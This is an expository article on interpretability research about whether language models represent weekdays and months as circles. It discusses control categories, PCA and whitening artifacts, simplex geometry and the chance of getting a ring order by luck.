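# Control categories and confounds in tests for cyclic and temporal representations in language models

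## What is claimed when a model is said to represent weekdays as a circle?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it runs, it turns every word into long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's output from these internal numbers. Since 2024, researchers in this field have reported that the lists for the weekdays lie around a circle in calendar order, as do the lists for the months. They call this a circular, or cyclic, representation.

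Researchers disagree about what the circle shows. Interpretations range from the modest claim that the model distinguishes the weekdays from one another to the ambitious claim that it represents their cyclic order and uses it to calculate. The circle could also result from a confound, another property of the words that would produce the same picture. A model's internal representations of any small, fixed set of words tend to separate, whether or not the words form a cycle, and a suitable projection can arrange them in a ring. To test for this, researchers repeat the analysis on a control category that has no cycle, such as the card suits, and check whether a ring appears there too.

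### Activations and the tools for looking at them

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Weekday names are convenient because each is a single token in many models, including the three that Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim studied in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the two steps in each layer. An attention step mixes information across tokens, then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. A token therefore has one vector at every layer, called its activation at that layer. In GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, each activation holds 768 numbers.

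Because attention brings in the preceding text, "Monday" has a different activation in every context. Researchers usually average these out. The centroid of a member $d$ is the mean of its activations over $n$ prompts,

$$c_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{d,i}.$$

Averaging can hide how much the activations for different weekdays overlap. Gupta and colleagues put each weekday into 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and averaged the activations from the 140 prompts into seven centroids. On excerpts from real web pages, they found that activations of one weekday typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their own centroid, while neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of that scatter was harmless, because context had mostly pushed all seven weekdays in the same direction. When the team kept the preceding text, swapped only the weekday, and subtracted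 the mean of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.

Points in 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the pictures come from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the overall mean $\bar a$ and finds the unit direction $u$ along which the points vary most, the one that maximises $\sum_i (u\cdot(a_i-\bar a))^2$. It then finds the direction at right angles to $u$ with the most remaining variance, and so on. A plot of two components projects the points onto a plane and loses any variation outside it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) showed that even the well-known weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B weave up and down along a third component.

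Unlike PCA, a linear probe uses labels. For seven weekdays, it has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each day $k$. It computes $w_k\cdot a + b_k$ for an activation $a$ and predicts the day with the highest score. A researcher fits the weights on some activations and measures accuracy on others. High accuracy means that a simple rule can extract the property from the activations. It does not show that the model itself ever extracts the property, as Belinkov stressed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and the probe computes its predictions outside the model.

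### The picture that began the discussion

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) plots activations from layer 7 of GPT-2-small, after isolating the relevant part with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler components. The weekdays fell into clusters at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, both in calendar order. The years of the twentieth century also ran around a ring in order, although 1900 does not follow 1999. Weekdays and months formed circles in Mistral 7B too. The axes were usually the second and third principal components, because the first carried a kind of intensity that shows up as distance from the centre. The whole shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

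Readers soon drew large conclusions from these plots. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, to which two of the paper's five authors belong, wrote in its public summary of Engels and colleagues that the circles are "the actual computational machinery the models use to reason about time", and that the model had apparently learned "something like a continuous clock". The paper contains more than plots, but these two phrases combine several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

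### Six claims

The weekdays are a closed category, a small, fixed set of words, called members, that can be listed in full. Card suits, blood types and months are also closed categories. Their small size is a practical problem because a researcher who holds back one weekday to test a probe has only six left to fit it on. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) faces this problem directly.

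Some closed categories have an order, which can be cyclic or open. In a cyclic order the first member follows the last, as January follows December, while an open order has two ends, as school grades do. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in terms from physics. They describe calendar time and the colour wheel as having "periodic" boundaries, and historical time and the number line as having "open" ones.

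With these terms, the claims that people rest on a weekday circle run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Separation: one can sort the activations by member.
2. Order: the members have a sequence, so that Tuesday lies nearer to Wednesday than to Friday.
3. Cyclic order: the sequence closes, and Sunday is as much a neighbour of Monday as Tuesday is.
4. Time: the arrangement concerns the passing of days, and not merely a list of words that happens to close on itself.
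5. Meaning between members: a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for something between them, such as late on Monday.
6. Use: the model computes with the circle when it works out an answer.

The claim that a model separates the weekdays is false if a probe trained to identify the day does no better than guessing on new sentences. This hardly ever happens, so separation is a weak claim. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes the members of a category as the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* answers that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and an accompanying post shows the same shapes for randomly assembled, nonsensical categories.

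If each day's pills were in a labelled jar and the jars were placed anywhere in the kitchen, you could still find Tuesday's pills, but the arrangement would have no sequence. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as an example from language. Suppose each breed has its own axis, with the value 1 for that breed and 0 for the rest. Any two breeds are then exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a poodle is no closer to a spaniel than to a husky. This arrangement is called a regular simplex. A probe would classify every breed perfectly, even though the arrangement has no order.

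A model can represent the weekdays in order without representing them as a cycle. If they lie along a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the order is right but Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends. Historical years are ordered in this way, though a plot can make them look cyclic. Modell and colleagues re-examined the twentieth-century years in GPT-2-small, which had formed a ring in an earlier plot. In three dimensions, they saw a single winding curve along which the years kept very nearly their true order (a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). A claim that weekdays are cyclic therefore depends largely on whether the step from Sunday back to Monday is similar to the other steps. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured between 44 and 60 degrees from each weekday centroid to the next around the centre of the ring. Seven equal steps would be about 51 degrees each, so there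 is no wide gap at the weekend in that plane.

Someone who cannot read English could make a round pill box with the weekdays in the correct cyclic order by copying the labels from another box, without using any knowledge of days. A model might likewise learn which weekday names occur together in text without representing time. Circles also appear for things unrelated to time. In the text embeddings that Modell and colleagues examined, colour names ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives both the circle of months and the "circle of fifths", a cyclic order of musical chords, from symmetries in how often the items occur together. If the same mathematics yields a ring for chords, a ring of months is not by itself evidence that a model represents time.

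The claim that a model represents weekdays as a circle can mean that it has seven discrete states arranged in calendar order, or that the points between them also have meaning, as the point halfway between three and four on a clock face means half past three. Engels and colleagues found nothing between adjacent days in their first plots. They then tried phrases such as "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B and took the resulting shift towards the next day as a sign of continuity. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B and measured it. Across 22 clock hours, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees. If a full day took up a seventh of the circle, that would be just under three hours, too little to represent the time from morning to midnight. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far. Sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday,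 sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, but still in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to form a circle, which is consistent with the calendar order found earlier. The points between days might still represent something nobody has tested, and the study covers only the weekday circle, but the evidence now leans against a continuous representation of time of day.

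Finally, a model can represent weekdays as a circle without using the circle to calculate. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but they don't enable it to do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues report that it solved only 8 of 49 weekday sums and 10 of 144 month sums, where guessing among the valid answers would give about 7 and 12. Even a model that can do the sums may not use its circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found circular months in Llama-3.1-8B and then traced how it answers "what month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. But Engels and colleagues had reported that altering the circle changes the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the claim that models use the circle remains contested. Testing it requires experiments on the model's computation, not just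 a plot of its representations.

Of the six claims, a cyclic order implies an order, and an order implies separation, but no other claim implies another. Hues may well have meaningful points between them even though they are not about time, while historical years are about time but not cyclic. A model could also do calendar arithmetic with seven discrete states and nothing in between. So a researcher who shows that altering the circle changes the model's answers has not shown that the circle is continuous or that it is about time.

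### Two senses of separation

"Weekdays separate in the activations" can mean that Monday's activations differ from Tuesday's, or that weekdays as a group differ from other words. A probe with seven possible answers tests whether the members differ from each other, and a probe with two answers, weekday or not, tests for the category. Park and colleagues describe both levels for animals, with one vector for being an animal and a polytope for the kinds of animal.

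Neither sense implies the other. Seven weekdays could form a clump far from all other words and be indistinguishable inside it, or they could be easy to tell apart while lying scattered among the names of cities. To see how the two come apart, let $m$ be the mean of all words under study and $\bar c$ the mean of the seven weekday centroids, and split a centroid as

$$c_d = m + (\bar c - m) + (c_d - \bar c).$$

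The middle term is the same for every weekday and separates the category from other words, while the last term separates the weekdays from one another. PCA on the weekday centroids alone begins by subtracting $\bar c$, which removes the middle term, so the usual ring plot cannot show whether weekdays stand apart from other words. Testing this requires including other words in the analysis, as Gupta and colleagues did by plotting excerpts ending in a weekday together with excerpts of equal length ending in other capitalised words.

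Those capitalised words are a suitable comparison for the category as a whole, but they are not a small set with members of their own, so they can't show whether a ring among the category's members is special. That requires a negative-control category, which shares the nuisance properties of the category under test (it is closed, about as large, and made of similarly common words) but lacks the structure the researcher claims. The right control depends on the claim. Card suits, which have no fixed order outside certain games, can test a claim of order. They are a poor test of whether the order closes into a ring, because an ordered strip would outscore them as easily as a ring would. School grades are better for that, because they are ordered but have two ends. For the claim that a circle represents time, the useful comparison is a cycle that doesn't involve time, such as the hues of the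 colour wheel.

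## Why do closed categories separate when their members have no order?

A card game is played differently when hearts are trumps than when clubs are. To respond correctly to text about the game, a language model must have different activations for "hearts" and "clubs". These activations can differ without encoding any order among the suits.

The difference is there from the first step, since each token has its own starting vector. It matters again at the last step, where the model predicts the next token. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a second vector for this purpose, its unembedding $\gamma(y)$. If $\lambda$ is the model's final activation for a text, the probability that $y$ comes next is

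$$P(y)=\frac{e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y')}}.$$

For two suits, the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{hearts})}{P(\text{clubs})}=\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{hearts})-\gamma(\text{clubs})\big).$$

If two suits had the same unembedding, they would be equally likely after every text. A model that can give the four suits any set of probabilities must be able to set three log ratios between those probabilities independently, which requires three linearly independent differences between the unembeddings. The four unembeddings therefore cannot lie in one plane. Such points are affinely independent and form a simplex, which is a triangle for three points and a tetrahedron for four. Its sides need not be equal, as they are in a regular simplex.

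### Room for every grouping

Affine independence is common when activations have hundreds of dimensions. Let $u$ be a fixed direction and $v$ a random direction in $n$ dimensions, both of length 1. If we rotate the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$ is $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. Its mean is 0 by symmetry. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means, so the mean of $v_1^2$ is $1/n$. The cosine therefore has variance $1/n$ and a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2-small, or about two degrees from a right angle.

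The squared distance between two random unit vectors at angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, which is close to 2 in high dimensions. Seven vectors make 21 pairs, and in 768 dimensions all 21 cosines will usually lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts every distance within about 5% of $\sqrt2$. So a model that had learned nothing about weekdays and gave each a random unit vector would still place them at the corners of a nearly regular simplex.

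Trained vectors are not random, and those of related words tend to point in similar directions. But a linear probe doesn't need right angles. Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be affinely independent centroids and choose any target number $t_i$ for each. The equations

$$w\cdot c_i+b=t_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,k$$

always have a solution, because affine independence means that the vectors $(c_i,1)$ are linearly independent. Set the target to $+1$ for some members and $-1$ for the rest, and the probe separates exactly those groups. There are 63 ways to divide seven weekdays into two groups, and a linear probe can find a boundary between the centroids for all of them, including Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the other four. If the centroids lay exactly on a flat ring, a straight cut could only divide it into two arcs, which allows 21 of the 63 groupings. A probe that succeeds at the other 42 is using directions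 outside the plane of the ring.

Single activations scatter around their centroids, which could blur the boundary between categories, but having many dimensions helps here too. Suppose the scatter has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In $n$ dimensions, a typical activation is then $\sigma\sqrt n$ from its own centroid, but only the scatter along the line between two centroids can move it past the midpoint. If the centroids are half that distance apart, they are nearly $14\sigma$ apart in 768 dimensions. An error then requires a deviation of almost $7\sigma$ toward the other centroid, which practically never happens. Real scatter is much less even, because context pushes activations mainly in a few directions, so the real margin is smaller. Still, categories that overlap heavily in a two-dimensional plot can be easy to separate in the full space.

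### Four suits with equal co-occurrence

Simple word-embedding models are a rough guide to the distances that a language model will learn from text. They learn one vector per word, and the inner product of two words' vectors roughly matches their co-occurrence, meaning how often the words appear near each other compared with chance. Language models are far more complicated, so what follows is an idealisation.

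Suppose that any two suits co-occur equally often. Card games give some reason to expect this, since a text about one suit is likely to name the others. Let every suit's vector have squared length $a$ and every pair of different suits have inner product $b$, with $b<a$. In the order hearts, diamonds, clubs, spades, the matrix of inner products is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&b&b\\ b&a&b&b\\ b&b&a&b\\ b&b&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

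The squared distance between any two suits is $a+a-2b=2(a-b)$. All six distances are equal, so the suits form a regular tetrahedron. Subtracting the mean of the four vectors, as PCA does, leaves each suit with a squared length of $\tfrac34(a-b)$ and each pair with an inner product of $-\tfrac14(a-b)$. The cosine between any two centred suits is therefore $-\tfrac13$, an angle of about 109.5 degrees, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. For $k$ members, the same steps give a regular simplex with a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$.

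Up to size and rotation, the suits now have these coordinates:

$$\text{hearts }(1,1,1),\quad \text{diamonds }(1,-1,-1),\quad \text{clubs }(-1,1,-1),\quad \text{spades }(-1,-1,1).$$

The first coordinate separates the red suits from the black ones. The second separates hearts and clubs, whose symbols are rounded, from spades and diamonds, whose symbols are pointed. The third separates hearts and spades, which bridge players call the major suits, from diamonds and clubs. A probe trained for any of these distinctions would get a perfect score, even though equal co-occurrence contains no information about colour, rank or shape. Four suits can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and the three coordinates of the tetrahedron make all three divisions.

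In real text, hearts may appear slightly more often with diamonds than with clubs, which brings the red suits closer together. With $a=1$, an inner product of 0.5 within a colour and 0.4 between colours gives distances of 1.00 and 1.10. The tetrahedron is slightly distorted, but every suit is as easy to identify as before. The suits must co-occur equally to be equally far apart, but they stay separate under nearly any other pattern. An order among the members requires a more specific pattern, such as months co-occurring less the further apart they are in the year.

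### What weekdays share with one another

The common inner product $b$ also affects how well the whole category separates from other words. The mean of the four suit vectors has squared length $(a+3b)/4$, so the more the members have in common, the further the whole group moves in a shared direction. A probe that sorts weekdays from other words can use that kind of shift, but many different properties can produce it.

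Weekdays fill the same slots in sentences, after words such as "on", "last" and "every", and similar text follows them. As names, they are capitalised in English. They are also common words and usually single tokens, while a rarer name may be split into several tokens with different activations. A probe that separates weekdays from a random sample of words could be relying on any of these properties. For example, it could do well by using a direction shared by capitalised words that follow "on", even if nothing in the activations represented weekdays in particular.

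The small number of words in a closed category is a separate problem. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found this while studying grammar in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran LLaMA-3-8B on the GUM treebank, which has 14,353 English sentences with each word tagged as one of 17 parts of speech. They then passed the activations from layer 30 through a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which only a few are active on any one token. For each part of speech, they trained a probe to tell its words from all others and ranked the features by their weight in that probe. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features were needed for 95% of the words in the class to have at least one active.

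Closed classes such as pronouns and conjunctions, which rarely gain new words, generally needed fewer features than open classes such as nouns and adjectives. The published percentages work out to 4 features for coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or"), 11 for determiners ("the", "a"), 34 for nouns and 81 for adjectives. A single probe, restricted to the 498 different features in all the selected groups, then chose among the 17 tags. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of the class it finds, averaged 0.90 over the eight closed classes and 0.80 over the six open ones. Much of this gap comes from interjections, an open class with few examples and a score of 0.52. Without them, the open average is 0.86.

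Bondielli and colleagues read the ranking mainly as a measure of how much the words in each class vary, and they warn against concluding that the model has a neater concept of "determiner" than of "adjective". If a class has a handful of fixed forms, a few features that each respond to one form will cover it, and no feature has to represent the class as a whole. Weekdays are an extreme case, since seven features, one for each name, would cover the whole category.

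In the same study, a probe on the starting vectors, which depend on the token but not its context, reached an accuracy of 0.88, the same as the probe on the sparse features. The raw activations at layer 30 reached 0.92. Bondielli and colleagues argue that word identity plays a minor role, because accuracy fell to 0.54 when they gave each word a random tag. This makes pure memorisation unlikely, but most of the information the probe uses is evidently available from the word alone.

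The selected features were also imprecise. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", the feature groups caught 94% of the tags they should have, but only 19% of the tags they indicated were correct. Some features responded to the first token of a sentence. When the team put "1." in front of a sentence beginning with "I", these features activated on the numeral instead of the pronoun. Researchers could similarly mistake a first-token feature for a weekday feature if they test weekdays in templates that begin with "Monday" and compare them with words from the middle of a sentence.

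The study covers one model and one sparse autoencoder. Checks at layers 2 and 15 gave similar totals of 530 and 501 features, but the team did not alter any feature to test whether the model uses it for grammar.

### Do natural categories form simplices?

If categories separate this easily, a simplex in a model's vectors may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Park and colleagues disagree with their critics about this.

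In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Park and colleagues claimed that simple categorical concepts, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form simplices. Their theorem assumes that the model can produce every possible set of probabilities over the category's values. This would be impossible if three values lay on a line, because moving along the line to make the third likelier would also change the ratio of the first two. In a triangle, the model can keep that ratio fixed by moving at right angles to the side joining the first two. Like the argument from the log ratios of the suits, this shows only that the values are affinely independent, and the distances between them can be anything. The assumption also doesn't require the values to belong together, since a model that can assign any probabilities to "dog", "sandwich" and "running" meets it too.

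For the experiments, they took the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and whitened them:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb E[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening rescales the vectors so that their variance is the same in every direction. The team then estimated one vector for each attribute, such as "bird", by looking for a direction along which all bird words have nearly the same value. The words clustered at the corners of a triangle and a tetrahedron when plotted in the space spanned by these vectors.

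In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on data that should not have formed simplices. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, formed simplices anyway. The animal categories still formed them when Gemma's unembeddings were replaced with a random, untrained matrix. The critics also found that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, whereas they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. That expectation is debatable, since joy and sadness occur in many of the same sentences, but in that case the vectors should be similar, and they weren't.

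Golechha and colleagues blame the whitening, together with the large number of dimensions. For a small set of words, the effect is easy to work out. Stack $k$ affinely independent vectors, with their mean subtracted, as the rows of a matrix $X$, and compute the whitening from these vectors alone. The inner products afterwards are

$$k\,X(X^\top X)^{+}X^\top=kI-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Every diagonal entry is $k-1$ and every other entry is $-1$, whatever the vectors were at the start. For $k=4$, this is the tetrahedron of the four suits again. So whitening turns any four affinely independent points into a regular simplex, and it would do the same to seven weekday centroids that lay almost perfectly on a ring, as long as they had a trace of variation in the other directions.

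Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening its whole vocabulary cannot do this exactly. It still fixes the average. If $N$ tokens have whitened vectors $g_1,\dots,g_N$, then $\sum_j g_jg_j^\top=NI$, and therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}(g_i\cdot g_j)^2=|g_i|^2.$$

The average squared length of the vectors after whitening is $n$. If they all have roughly that squared length, the average squared cosine between them is $1/n$, as for random directions. In Gemma, the typical cosine is then 0.022, so two vectors should be nearly at right angles by default, although individual pairs can be much more alike.

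The same default affects another claim by Park and colleagues, that a hierarchy shows up as right angles. They predict that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Imagine that the four suits have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and let "red" be the mean of hearts and diamonds. Then

$$\text{red}\cdot(\text{hearts}-\text{red})=\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0,$$

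as predicted. But a made-up group of hearts and clubs gives the same zero. The result comes from averaging over a group that includes the member, and the meaning of the group plays no part.

The final version of the paper (2025) does not mention the critique, but several of its experiments are relevant to it. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which keeps the same set of vectors but removes their connection with meaning. They took 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words, and tested it on the rest. On a scale where words in the group should score 1 and all others 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 with the real unembeddings and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. Related groups, such as birds and mammals, also had similar vectors with the real unembeddings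 but not with the shuffled ones.

The evidence from the right angles is weaker. Park and colleagues found them in the shuffled data too, and they explain in an appendix that this happens because every mammal word is also in the animal group. When they drew a separate 70% sample for each group, so that one no longer contained the other, the right angles remained in the real data, while the shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2. So meaning has some effect, but the effect depends on whitening, since the right angles vanished without it.

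The simplices received no such test. The plot of the animal categories has no shuffled version, and it shows the same words used to estimate the vectors. With 2,048 dimensions, one can find directions that gather almost any few hundred words into chosen groups, which is why this worked for the nonsense categories. The paper also weakened its claim. It moved the theorem about simplices to an appendix, and its abstract now says that categories form polytopes. The paper defines a category's polytope as the smallest convex shape containing its vectors, so every category with vectors has one, and no experiment could show otherwise. Park and colleagues kept this wording in their April 2025 conference talk, which included the shuffled comparison for similarities between groups but not for the polytopes.

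The critics are therefore right about the shapes, but the evidence that categories separate from other words still stands. A nonsense category can look perfect on the words used to build it, but in the shuffled data such categories failed on new words, and the real noun groups mostly passed that test. This evidence comes from large open groups, in which the model can place a bird name that the probe has never seen. It does not carry over easily to weekdays, because there is no eighth weekday to test. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the whitening method is limited to the final layer, whereas the weekday rings come from activations inside the model. In those activations, we should expect a category with no order to form a simplex, so calendar order has to appear as a departure from that shape.

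## How can a category without a cycle be drawn as a ring?

A two-dimensional plot can show the four card suits as a ring even though they have no cyclic order. If the suits are equally distant from one another, they form a regular tetrahedron. Projecting the tetrahedron along the line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges puts its four corners at the corners of a square.

Ignoring the third number in the suit coordinates worked out earlier puts hearts at (1, 1), diamonds at (1, −1), spades at (−1, −1) and clubs at (−1, 1), so the order around the ring is hearts, diamonds, spades, clubs. Ignoring the second number instead gives hearts, diamonds, clubs, spades, and ignoring the first gives hearts, clubs, diamonds, spades. These are the only three ways to order four suits in a ring, if rotations and mirror images count as the same order, and the tetrahedron produces an evenly spaced ring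 for each.

### A ring for every order

The same thing happens with more members. Number $n$ equally distant points from 0 to $n-1$ and give each its own axis, as with the dog breeds, so that point $k$ has its only 1 in place $k$. *Calibrated simplex-mapping classification* (2021) includes a proof that all regular simplices of the same size are congruent, so whatever holds for these points also holds for any $n$ equally distant activations. Now take two directions with the entries

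$$u_k=\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n},\qquad v_k=\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\,\sin\frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

For three or more points, both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. To project a point onto a direction, we take their inner product, and since point $k$ has a single 1, this just picks out the $k$-th entry. Point $k$ therefore lands at

$$\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{n}\right),$$

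which is a corner of a regular polygon. The points run around the polygon in the order in which we numbered them. If we number them differently, we get a different plane and an equally perfect polygon.

Each of these planes holds a fair amount of the variance. After we subtract the mean, each of the $n$ points has squared length $1-1/n$, for a total of $n-1$. Within the plane, each point has squared length $2/n$, for a total of 2. The plane therefore holds $2/(n-1)$ of the variance, which is 33% for seven members and 18% for twelve.

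For an example, take apple, river, chair, cloud, tiger, bridge and lamp. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used these nouns in their experiments because they have no natural order. If a model placed them equally far apart, one plane would show them in the order just given and another would show them alphabetically:

| Word | Plane for the order given | Plane for alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
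| apple | (0.53, 0.00) | (0.53, 0.00) |
| river | (0.33, 0.42) | (−0.12, −0.52) |
| chair | (−0.12, 0.52) | (−0.12, 0.52) |
| cloud | (−0.48, 0.23) | (−0.48, 0.23) |
| tiger | (−0.48, −0.23) | (0.33, −0.42) |
| bridge | (−0.12, −0.52) | (0.33, 0.42) |
| lamp | (0.33, −0.42) | (−0.48, −0.23) |

Both columns contain the same seven corners of a heptagon, and each plane accounts for a third of the variance. River and tiger are 1.04 apart in the first plane, the farthest two corners can be, but are neighbours in the second, 0.46 apart. In the full space they are 1.41 apart, as is every other pair.

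Some researchers use this projection on purpose. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (2013) describes a method that summarises data by a few extreme examples, and displays those examples evenly spaced around a circle. The basic display doesn't determine their order, so the paper proposes ordering them by their distances in the original space. This is a sensible way to draw a diagram, but the circle is a drawing convention and doesn't reflect any structure in the data.

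### Why PCA does not settle the plane

Researchers who plot weekdays don't usually pick a plane by hand. They leave the choice to PCA, which sounds like a safeguard. But equally distant points vary by the same amount in every direction they span. If $w$ is a direction of length 1 whose entries add up to zero, the total variation along it is

$$\sum_k w_k^2=1,$$

whichever direction we choose. PCA has nothing to maximise, so small accidents in the data decide which plane comes first.

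Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, describe this problem for PCA in general. They drew 25 samples from a round two-dimensional cloud, and the principal components pointed in a different direction each time. Larger samples don't help when the true variances are equal, because each new sample can still give entirely different components.

Exact ties are rare in real data, so Szwagier and Pennec also asked how close two variances must be to be treated as equal. With 1,000 samples, they found that the gap must be less than 21% of the larger variance. Other statistical criteria gave them thresholds of 10 to 20%. Their formula gives 41% for 140 samples, the number of prompts from which Gupta and colleagues computed their weekday centroids. The 41% is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent samples from a normal distribution and prompts that share a template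 aren't independent.

A tie in variance between two components is harmless if both are in the plot. The two axes of a real, regular ring have equal variances, and this tie affects only how the ring is rotated within its plane. But if the last component in the plot ties with the first one left out, the choice of plane is arbitrary.

The slightly uneven suits from earlier, where suits of the same colour are closer together, show how this can happen. The first component separates red from black and accounts for 41% of the variance. The other two directions account for 29% each, so the second axis can be any mixture of them. One mixture gives a rectangle in the order hearts, diamonds, spades, clubs. Another swaps the two black suits, and a third puts them on the same spot.

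A plane chosen by chance will rarely show a perfect polygon, and the points will usually scatter unevenly around the centre. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) gives an example with text embeddings. Two versions of an embedding model separated the emotions into distinct clusters, but their PCA plots showed no clear pattern and captured little of the variance. A version trained to arrange emotions in a circle produced a clear ring that captured much more of it. So PCA doesn't turn every category into a ring, and a low share of the variance is a reason to be wary of a plot.

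The risk grows when a researcher looks at several planes and publishes the best one. Engels and colleagues say that their plots use the components that show circular structure most clearly. They had a reason to skip the first component, but researchers often have no such reason for the components they choose. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied PCA to per-token measurements called susceptibilities and found that the components from the third onwards explained similar amounts of variance. It acknowledges that it isn't obvious why a plot should use the third rather than the fourth, fifth or sixth.

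Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem. If the seven centroids really are equally far apart, they will be equally far apart on new prompts too, and a plane chosen because it showed a ring will show the same ring again.

### Fitted circles and discarded lengths

A researcher can also fit the plane directly. Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle on which each weekday has its calendar position. The centroids of seven equally distant words span six dimensions, and a probe that used all six could fit the words exactly to the seven positions on the circle, in any order. A probe that used five of the six would explain five sixths (83%) of the variance in the target positions, averaged over all orders. For twelve words, five dimensions would explain five elevenths (45%). A good fit to the centroids is therefore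 weak evidence of a weekday circle. Engels and colleagues used the probe mainly to change the model's answers, and the fit alone cannot explain how well that worked.

Discarding the lengths of vectors can also produce a ring. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) re-examined measurements of 88 fossil teeth. A PCA plot that captured about 94% of the variance suggested clusters, but he found a ring with two other methods and concluded that the plot was misleading. The evidence for the ring was strong only when he used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two points and ignores their lengths. I therefore doubt that the ring is real, or at least that it is independent of the method, because nearly all the variation lies in a plane, and even a filled disc around the origin becomes a circle once every point has the same length. The same caution applies to activations rescaled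 to unit length before plotting.

### How often is the order right by luck?

Any scatter of points around a centre has an order, which we can read off by going around it. If the category has no order of its own and the plane is random, every cyclic order is equally likely. There are $n!$ ways to list $n$ members, but each cycle appears in $2n$ of these lists, because we can start at any member and go either way round. This leaves

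$$\frac{n!}{2n}=\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

different cyclic orders.

| Members | Example | Possible cyclic orders | Variance in a perfect ring of equally distant points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | seasons, compass points | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | | 12 | 50% |
| 6 | | 60 | 40% |
| 7 | weekdays | 360 | 33% |
| 12 | months | 19,958,400 | 18% |

An experiment by David and Fomin shows why the lists overstate the number of alternatives. They told Gemma-31B that the weekdays now came in a scrambled order, then compared the distances between its activations with all 5,040 lists. The scrambled order tied for the best fit with 14 other lists. Thirteen of these were the same cycle with a different start or direction, and the last nearly matched it.

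One chance in 360 sounds small, but it applies to a single plot. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and five principal components can be paired in ten ways, so a researcher who checks every pair at every layer looks at 320 planes. If the weekdays had no order in the model, the expected number of planes showing them in calendar order would be

$$\frac{320}{360}\approx0.9.$$

If the looks were independent, the chance of finding at least one such plane would be 59%. Most of these accidental rings would be lopsided, so also requiring even spacing will leave fewer of them.

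Checks at different layers are not independent, however, because neighbouring layers have much in common. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found a weekday plane at layer 8 and used it to change the model's answers at layer 6, where it worked slightly better than at layer 8.

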